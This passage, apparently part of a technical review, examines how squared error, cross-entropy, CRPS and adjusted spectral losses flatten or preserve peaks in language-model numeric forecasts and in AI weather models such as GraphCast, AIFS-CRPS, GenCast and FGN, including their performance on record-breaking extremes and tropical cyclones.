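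This contradicts the earlier result less directly than it seems to. Park and colleagues tested what happens when the available series is noisier. Yin and colleagues started from the original series and combined forecasts from many slightly different versions of it, so the combined forecast depends less on the exact digits in any one version.

On GasRateCO2, a benchmark series of gas readings, their method cut LLMTime's absolute error from 0.160 to 0.039. But the best noise level depended on the model. On readings from an electricity transformer, noise at 0.5 percent of the series' standard deviation improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's forecasts by 63 percent, while noise at 2 percent made them 4 percent worse. Noise never improved DeepSeek-V3's forecasts by more than 4 percent.

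The language models' training data may have included the benchmark series, so Yin and colleagues also tested 13 synthetic, private or recent series that it was unlikely to include. The absolute error fell on all 13, but by less than 20 percent on 11.

The theory behind the method is weaker than the results. According to the central lemma, noise lowers the average of forecast minus target. This difference is signed, so a forecast that was far too low would satisfy the lemma.

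### What these tests measured about peaks

There is almost no direct evidence on whether language models that write forecasts as text keep the height of real peaks. Park's and Yin's groups both measured squared and absolute error, and both used the median of sampled forecasts, which drops spikes that fall at different hours in different samples.

Nobody in these studies compared the heights of sampled peaks with those of real ones. Gruver and colleagues came closest, because they also scored the likelihood of whole continuations, which depends on how the steps fit together. On the eight real series, LLMTime had a better likelihood than all the standard forecasters they compared it with. A model could score well on this test by giving realistic curves more probability, or just by forecasting trends and seasonal patterns better.

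Much more evidence exists about predicting single numbers from text or tables, but it is relevant to peaks only for what it shows about the predicted distributions.

### Digit heads against other output layers

In *Decoding-based Regression*, Song and Bahri (2025) used the same kind of encoder throughout and changed only the head, the last part of the network, which turns the encoder's output into a prediction. One head returned a single number and was trained on squared error. Others returned probabilities over equal bins, a mixture of Gaussians, or digits written one at a time by a small transformer trained on cross-entropy.

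The digit heads predicted single values about as well as the single-number head. On a set of synthetic functions with five inputs, the rank correlation between predictions and true values was 0.896 for the better digit head and 0.891 for the single-number head. With 20 inputs, the single-number head did slightly better, with 0.868 against 0.861. On real tabular data, the digit head did better in most tasks.

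The differences were larger for whole distributions. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) on four of the datasets. The digit head here outputs values that Song and Bahri first scaled to a fixed range.

| Dataset | Gaussian mixture | Digits | Equal bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.12 | 0.34 | 1.33 |
| Bike | 4.59 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Kin 40K | 7.49 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Wine | 0.05 | 0.21 | 1.67 |

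The mixture was best on four of the 11 datasets in their main comparison and very poor on some others. The digit heads stayed below 0.7 on all of them.

Song and Bahri also derive how many digits a model should use. They write values between 0 and 1 in binary, with $k$ binary digits, and learn a smooth density $f$ from $N$ examples. Apart from small terms, the expected squared error of the learned density is

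$$\frac{2^{-2k}}{12}\int_0^1 f'(y)^2\,dy+\frac{2^k}{N}$$

Each extra digit cuts the error from coarse bins (the first term) to a quarter but doubles the error from having too few examples per bin (the second term). For a bell curve and 16,384 examples, about five digits were best. With 1,024 examples and many digits, the error of the equal bins matched the formula, but the digit head had a lower error, probably because it tended to learn a smoother distribution than the scattered examples implied.

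In a separate test, the heads had to fit curves with abrupt jumps and steep rises. One digit head reproduced the shapes well, while the single-number head fit them poorly. Each input had only one correct output, so the conditional mean was the curve itself. The single-number head therefore failed to learn a predictable shape, which is a different problem from flattening peaks by averaging over uncertain ones.

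Writing numbers as digits can also distort the mean forecast, because a model can give a tiny probability to a huge number. If one kiln sample in a thousand came out as 10,000 kW, the mean forecast would rise from 2 kW to about 12 kW, while the median would stay at zero. Song and Bahri reduced such errors by training the model to write each number several times and taking a majority vote on each digit.

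A lower sampling temperature also removes stray values, but it can remove real peaks. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, a 20 percent chance of a firing becomes about 6 percent. Song and Bahri found that a temperature of about 1 usually matched the true distribution best.

### The likeliest answer and the average answer

Many users of language models take the most likely text as the answer. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is the right choice only if all wrong answers count as equally bad, however far off they are. In the paper's example, a model predicts a review's star rating and gives one star a probability of 0.3, three stars 0.3 and five stars 0.4.

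| Answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest, 5 stars | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Median, 3 stars | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Mean, 3.2 stars | 2.76 | 1.44 |

Regression-aware inference samples several answers and returns their mean or median, depending on the error measure. The tests used Google's PaLM-2 models, with 16 samples per question. In one task, the models scored how similar two sentences were, from 0 to 5. In the other, they predicted the star ratings of product reviews. The table compares this method with choosing the most likely token at each step.

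| Model size | Similarity, root mean squared error | Reviews, absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1.078 → 1.028 | 0.495 → 0.474 |
| Medium | 0.685 → 0.649 | 0.301 → 0.285 |
| Largest | 0.628 → 0.610 | 0.294 → 0.291 |

The gains were smaller for the largest model, sometimes because its answers were already less spread out. Lukasik and colleagues list time series among the outputs they did not test.

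Averaging sampled forecasts flattens the peaks again. An average can be 3.2 stars, a rating no customer can give, and averaging the kiln's samples hour by hour would turn their spikes into the flat 2 kW line.

Lukasik and colleagues reweighted the samples to a temperature of one quarter, so the averages in the second table came from a sharpened distribution. For the kiln, this would cut the predicted chance of a firing in any one hour from 20 to 0.4 percent and the mean to 0.04 kW, so even the forecast's average level would be wrong.

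The most likely text can also lose the peak. If the potter skips firing one afternoon in five, a text of five zeros has a probability of 20 percent, while a text that puts the firing at any particular hour has a probability of 16 percent, so the most likely forecast is flat.

### Putting squared error back into training

If a model has learned the right probabilities, its mean is automatically right. In practice, *TRACT* (2025) notes, averaging the answers of a model fine-tuned on cross-entropy can still leave a large error. Lukasik and colleagues responded in 2025 with regression-aware fine-tuning, or RAFT, which trains the average directly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, state its loss for one example in the form

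$$(\hat y-y)^2-\lambda\log p(y),\qquad \hat y=\sum_k k\,p(k)$$

where $p(k)$ is the model's probability for the number $k$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the ordinary cross-entropy term. For models that reason in text before answering, the cross-entropy term also covers the reasoning.

The cross-entropy term matters for peaks because the squared-error term depends only on the forecast's mean. For one hour of the kiln's load, the squared-error term is the same whether the model predicts 2 kW with certainty or an 80 percent chance of zero and a 20 percent chance of 10 kW. With both terms, the true distribution still minimizes the expected loss, and a user can sample full-sized peaks from it.

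Zhang and colleagues applied this loss in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes those with a high reward more likely. Their models judge the quality of a text by writing out their reasoning and then a score. The squared error applies to the mean of the score's distribution, and training also favours reasoning that leads to a better mean. With a model of 32 billion parameters, the correlation with the reference scores was 8.4 points higher than with a fine-tuned baseline. Zhang and colleagues prove that the conditional mean gives the highest possible correlation, but any positive rescaling of it gives the same correlation, so a better correlation does not show whether the amplitude is right.

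Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, apply squared error in a way that is riskier for peaks. Their method, GenRe², starts with a digit head trained on cross-entropy, samples complete numbers from it and rewards each one by minus its own squared error. For a sampled number $a$ and an outcome $Y$ with mean $m$, the expected reward is

$$-\mathrm{Var}(Y)-(a-m)^2$$

This is highest when the model always writes $m$, so an ideal model trained this way on the kiln's five hours would write 2 kW for every hour, with certainty. Sampling could not undo the flattening, because it would be in the distribution itself.

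Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On 100 tabular tasks, the new training reduced the typical error of the averaged predictions from 0.533 to 0.515, compared with 0.556 for a single-number head. On a bike-sharing dataset, it cut the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their spread, by more than half. They also drew many samples and kept only the one closest to the outcome. With enough samples, the original model did better on this test, which suggests that the new training had removed some possible outcomes. They warn that this training can make distributions too narrow and poorly calibrated.

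They also report that the samples moved closer to the outcomes in Wasserstein distance. But with one outcome per case, this distance is the loss Chernov used to retrain Chronos, and it can fall even if the distribution loses its rare peaks.

A language model can also be used to predict a number without writing out its digits. *RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) attaches a small numeric head to a language model whose weights stay fixed. The head, trained on squared error, repeatedly gathers information from the model's internal representation of the text and then returns one number. On six datasets of text similarity, translation quality and code quality, RELISH's error relative to the range of the scores was 19.7 percent lower than that of RAFT, the next-best method.

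The table gives what an ideal model would learn for one of the kiln's five hours under each kind of training.

| Training | What the squared error applies to | Learned forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on digits | nothing | 0 kW with 80%, 10 kW with 20% |
| RAFT with both terms | the mean of the distribution | 0 kW with 80%, 10 kW with 20% |
| RAFT with squared error only | the mean of the distribution | any distribution with a mean of 2 kW |
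| GenRe² | each sampled number | 2 kW with certainty |
| RELISH | the only output | 2 kW |

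## Weather models

Weather researchers routinely measure the height of peaks, which the studies of forecasts written as text rarely did. They can measure it separately for features of every size, from continent-wide pressure systems to single storms. Broad patterns stay predictable for longer than small features, so if squared error flattens whatever is uncertain, it should erase fine detail first, and more of it the further ahead a model forecasts.

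GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model from 2023, allows a direct test of how training loss affects peaks. It uses two successive states of the atmosphere to predict the state six hours later. Each predicted state consists of about 86 million numbers covering wind, temperature, humidity and pressure around the globe. To forecast further ahead, the model takes its own predictions as input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. *Efficient Fine-Tuning of 37-Level GraphCast with the Canadian Global Deterministic Analysis* (Subich, 2025) gives GraphCast's loss as a weighted squared error over all grid cells, heights, variables and lead times. The training data came mainly from ERA5, a gridded reconstruction of past weather.

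### The amplitude rule at each scale

Subich and colleagues split each global map into spherical harmonics, which are wave patterns on a sphere. The wavenumber $k$ is roughly the number of waves that fit around the globe, so wavenumber 100 means a wavelength of about 400 km. The squared error of a map equals the sum of the squared errors of its waves, so it can be split by scale:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\sum_k\Big(P_k+Q_k-2\sqrt{P_kQ_k}\;c_k\Big)$$

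Here $P_k$ is the energy of the forecast at wavenumber $k$ (the sum of its squared wave heights), $Q_k$ is the energy of the real weather at that wavenumber, and the coherence $c_k$ is the correlation between the forecast and the real weather at that scale. Dividing each term by $Q_k$ and writing the amplitude ratio as $A_k=\sqrt{P_k/Q_k}$ gives $A_k^2+1-2A_kc_k$. This is the earlier amplitude formula, so the error at each scale is lowest when the amplitude ratio equals the coherence.

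Subich and colleagues tracked both quantities during the training of a coarser version of GraphCast, using temperature about 1.5 km above sea level. At wavelengths of 400 km, the two adjusted quickly from their random starting values and then stayed close together. When training was extended from single steps to forecasts of up to 72 hours, the longer forecasts became smoother. The network was the same and the loss still used squared error, but the loss now covered times that were harder to predict.

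Forecasts keep fine detail where the network can predict it. For example, air temperature two metres above the ground depends strongly on elevation, which GraphCast always receives as an input, and GraphCast's forecasts of this temperature show very little smoothing.

### Separate charges for amplitude and misplacement

The squared error can also be written as two charges at each scale:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\sum_k\Big[\big(\sqrt{P_k}-\sqrt{Q_k}\big)^2+2\sqrt{P_kQ_k}\,(1-c_k)\Big]$$

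The first term charges for the wrong amplitude and the second for waves in the wrong place. But the second term also contains the forecast's own energy, so a flatter forecast pays less for misplacement. Subich and colleagues removed this discount by using the larger of the two energies instead:

$$\mathrm{AMSE}=\sum_k\Big[\big(\sqrt{P_k}-\sqrt{Q_k}\big)^2+2\max(P_k,Q_k)\,(1-c_k)\Big]$$

In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.6, the relative squared error was 0.64 at an amplitude ratio of 0.6 and 0.80 at full amplitude. With a coherence of 0.6, the adjusted loss is still 0.80 at full amplitude, but at a ratio of 0.6 it is 0.96 instead of 0.64.

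The adjusted loss involves no likelihood, and the network still returns one forecast for each starting state. If the real energy at a scale is known in advance, the best forecast at that scale has the pattern of the conditional mean, amplified to match that energy. Consistent with this, the original and retrained models produced very similar fine structures in forecasts of winter storm Eunice in 2022, but the structures were stronger in the retrained model.

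Amplification doesn't help where the mean has no pattern to amplify. For the kiln that fires in one of five equally likely hours, with ordinary frequencies in place of spherical harmonics, a flat line at 2 kW has an expected loss of 240, and a full spike in a guessed hour has 160. But an upside-down spike, with −6 kW in one hour and 4 kW in the others, also has 160, because it has the same energy at each frequency as the full spike. Rain is more like the kiln's load than temperature is, since it is local and never negative, and the retrained model's rain forecasts scored worse than the original's at short lead times.

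### Retraining GraphCast

Subich and colleagues started from the published weights of a 13-level GraphCast and trained it further on the adjusted loss, first on single steps and then on forecasts of up to 72 hours. This took 26.2 GPU-days, while Subich puts the original training of the larger 37-level GraphCast at about 2.5 accelerator-years.

They tested the result on the weather of 2022. The original model's five-day forecasts were missing a quarter of the real energy by wavenumber 32, so they put its effective resolution, the finest scale at which it behaved realistically, at 1,250 km. The retrained model did not lose fine detail in this way, but its long forecasts had more energy than the real atmosphere at scales finer than about 160 km, which they took as its effective resolution. The improvement from 1,250 to 160 km therefore compares two different limits, one set by missing detail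 and the other by excess detail.

The excess was worse in a version that had only the single-step stage. Its limit was about 450 km, and its long forecasts were less accurate at all scales.

Two control runs used the same starting weights, data and schedule, but one used squared error as the loss and the other used absolute error. Both models still smoothed fine detail too much, although the one trained on absolute error kept somewhat more detail at scales between 250 and 1,250 km. The sharpness therefore came from the adjusted loss, not the extra training. These runs isolate the effect of the loss better than any comparison between released time-series models.

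The extra training did account for much of the improvement in accuracy. Subich and colleagues combined nine forecasts for the same time, started at 12-hour intervals, into a makeshift ensemble and scored it with CRPS. The table gives the scores in kelvins for temperature at an altitude of about 1.5 km.

| Further training | 2.5 days ahead | 5 days | 7.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (published GraphCast) | 0.428 | 0.691 | 1.003 |
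| Squared error | 0.419 | 0.664 | 0.949 |
| Absolute error | 0.410 | 0.654 | 0.947 |
| Adjusted loss | 0.418 | 0.653 | 0.935 |

At 7.5 days, more training on squared error brought 0.054 K of the 0.068 K gain.

The adjusted loss mattered more for storms. Five days ahead, both the original and the retrained model placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position, but the original made it unrealistically weak. Across the tropical cyclones of 20 June to 19 September 2022, the original model's storms were also too weak, increasingly so at longer lead times, while the retrained model's were about as strong as those in the weather maps used for training. The two models had equivalent position errors. Air currents thousands of kilometres wide steer a cyclone, and GraphCast already forecast those well, whereas the storm itself is small enough that training with squared error smooths it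 out.

### Models that return samples

GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model that samples the weather 12 hours ahead, feeds that sample back in and repeats (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*). Independent runs, called members, form an ensemble of possible futures. GenCast also trains on squared error, but it learns to remove noise. It generates each sample in denoising steps that gradually settle on one future, so its samples stay sharp.

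The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) built two versions of its model AIFS, which allow a closer comparison of losses. The first trains on squared error. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) presents the second, which has a similar design but adds random noise inside the network and trains on a form of CRPS.

For each training example, the program runs the network two or four times from the same starting weather, with different noise each time, and each run produces one ensemble member. The loss is lower when members are close to the outcome and when they differ from each other, which keeps them sharp. Suppose a storm will hit exactly one of five equally likely towns and raise the wind there by 10 m/s. If two members both predict 2 m/s everywhere, their average distance from the outcome, summed over the towns, is 16 and they don't differ at all, so the loss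 is 16. If each member instead puts a full storm in a randomly chosen town, the expected distance from the outcome is still 16, but the members differ from each other by 16 on average. The loss subtracts half of that difference, leaving 8. Averaging many such members gives 2 m/s in every town, so the ensemble mean is as smooth as a squared-error forecast.

The "fair" version of CRPS corrects for the small number of ensemble members, but if all members except one match the outcome exactly, the last can take any value without changing the score. Lang and colleagues prevent this by mixing 95 percent of the fair score with 5 percent of the uncorrected one.

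In tests by Lang and colleagues, the squared-error AIFS lost more fine-scale energy the further ahead it forecast, while individual members of AIFS-CRPS kept theirs. An early AIFS-CRPS had too much fine detail in fields that should be smooth. Lang and colleagues traced this to the network's design. The network predicted changes to the current weather map, so to move a feature it had to cancel the old copy exactly, and any remnants built up from step to step. Coarsening the current map before adding the changes largely solved the problem, with no change to the loss.

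From February to September 2024, AIFS-CRPS scored 5 to 20 percent better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on many variables, though it was often worse high in the atmosphere.

### Whole storms from a loss on single locations

Like the kiln's hourly CRPS, a CRPS summed over the five towns doesn't distinguish a model that samples whole storms from one that samples each town's weather separately. Alet and colleagues still obtained realistic weather patterns from FGN, a model trained on fair CRPS computed separately at each location.

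For each step of a member's forecast, FGN draws just 32 random numbers and uses them throughout the network. Its 87 million outputs can therefore vary in only 32 independent ways, so the network can't vary each location independently. The FGN paper suggests that the easiest way to get all the locations right is then to learn how they depend on each other.

When scored on the highest value within regions of different sizes, FGN beat GenCast in 99 percent of comparisons, by 7.5 percent on average. FGN is larger and takes shorter time steps, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of training with CRPS instead of diffusion, but a reduced version with a single smaller network still beat GenCast in almost every test. FGN's tight constraint may also have a drawback, since some of its humidity maps show a faint honeycomb pattern.

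| Model | Loss | Forecast examined | Fine detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | squared error | single forecast | fades with lead time |
| Retrained GraphCast | adjusted squared error | single forecast | kept, with excess in long forecasts |
| AIFS | squared error | single forecast | fades with lead time |
| AIFS-CRPS | almost fair CRPS | one member | kept |
| GenCast | squared error on denoising | one sample | kept |
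| FGN | fair CRPS | one member | kept, with minor artefacts |

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast and two other single-forecast AI models with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics model, on every case in 2020 where the weather at a grid cell on land broke its 1979–2017 record for that month. The AI models were mostly more accurate over the whole year, but HRES was more accurate on the records at nearly all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, with an error that grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken.

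Zhang and colleagues see this as a failure to extrapolate, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme weather in the training data, but a forecast that perfectly predicted the mean outcome would show a similar pattern. If forecasts and outcomes follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.95, such a forecast falls short by about 1 K on average when the outcome is 10 K above normal, and by about 2 K when it is 20 K above. Averaging doesn't easily explain their finding that the gap to HRES was widest at short lead times, when the future is least uncertain.

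Choosing cases by their outcome also favours forecasts that predict extremes readily, because it ignores false alarms. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this and added tests that count false alarms, and HRES also scored best on those. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then examined the choice of measure using forecasts for 2022. The table gives its results for heat records, pooled over lead times of one to ten days.

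| Model | Real records missed | Forecast records that were false alarms | Forecast records per real record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |

HRES generally had the lowest squared error on records that actually occurred. At longer lead times, it had the highest error under a weighted squared error that also counts false alarms. This measure is biased in the opposite direction from the first, since it can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Separating the information in the forecasts from errors of scale showed that most of the differences came from scale. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that GraphCast beat HRES on records for every variable and lead time once both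 had been recalibrated into probabilities. A user could therefore get more useful warnings from GraphCast by lowering the alarm threshold than by taking its temperatures literally.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that it is unfair to compare a mean forecast with a single physics run, which is one possible future, much like a sample. Their data show the effect of averaging even without a neural network. In more than 80 percent of cases where a heat record was broken, HRES, a single physics run, was hotter than the mean of ECMWF's physics ensemble.

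One comparison of whole ensembles used temperatures over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records, depending on lead time, were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble. The range was 11 to 21 percent for GenCast and 9 to 17 percent for FGN. The AI ensembles also predicted about the right number of records, while real records were 48 percent more common than the physics ensemble had predicted three days ahead.

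Part of the gap arose because the physics ensemble's members were too similar. A standard statistical correction cut the ensemble's share of missed records to between 9 and 16 percent, but its probabilities for records were still less accurate than the AI models'. The AI models kept their advantage when forecasts were checked against weather station data, but the advantage became inconsistent when the reference was ERA5.

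These results make a hard limit on extrapolation unlikely for heat, since GenCast and FGN also learned mainly from past weather. However, their training data included some recent extremes. According to Alet and colleagues, the operational GenCast is trained further on data from 2016 up to the start of each forecast year, which includes years after the 1979–2017 record period. Temperature is also a smooth field, so success with heat records is weak evidence that a model can forecast a storm's peak winds.

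### Other reasons for weak storms

AI models still tend to underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones, according to *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026).

Some of the flattening comes from the training data. Subich and colleagues found that ECMWF's weather maps show cyclones as weaker than observers recorded. At North American weather stations in the winter of 2022, the windiest 2 percent of readings were above about 11.5 m/s, but the cutoff for the windiest 2 percent in the maps was about 10 m/s. A model that reproduced the maps perfectly would therefore still underestimate strong winds.

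GraphCast's loss also gives surface wind and pressure a tenth of the weight of surface temperature, so errors in them have less influence on training. But Subich and colleagues kept these weights and the same kind of data when they retrained GraphCast, and the storms it forecast became about as strong as those in the maps. Squared error therefore explains most of the gap between GraphCast's forecasts and the maps, and the maps themselves explain the rest.

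How rarely an event appears in the training data can also matter. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which another AI model, FourCastNet, forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included them.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a cyclone model that addresses both the data and the loss. The model, an FGN, was trained on global weather and records of nearly 5,000 historical storms, so it learns a cyclone's strength from the storm records as well as from smoothed maps. On cyclones from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of track, strength and wind extent were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. It used data on a 28 km grid, much coarser than forecasters had thought necessary for predicting strength. No version trained on squared error is available for comparison, so it is unknown how much CRPS contributed.

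An ensemble also lets forecasters average storms without flattening them. Alet and colleagues locate the cyclone in each FGN member and then average the positions into a single track. A forecaster can average the members' peak winds in the same way. Averaging the wind maps instead would smear the storm across its possible positions.
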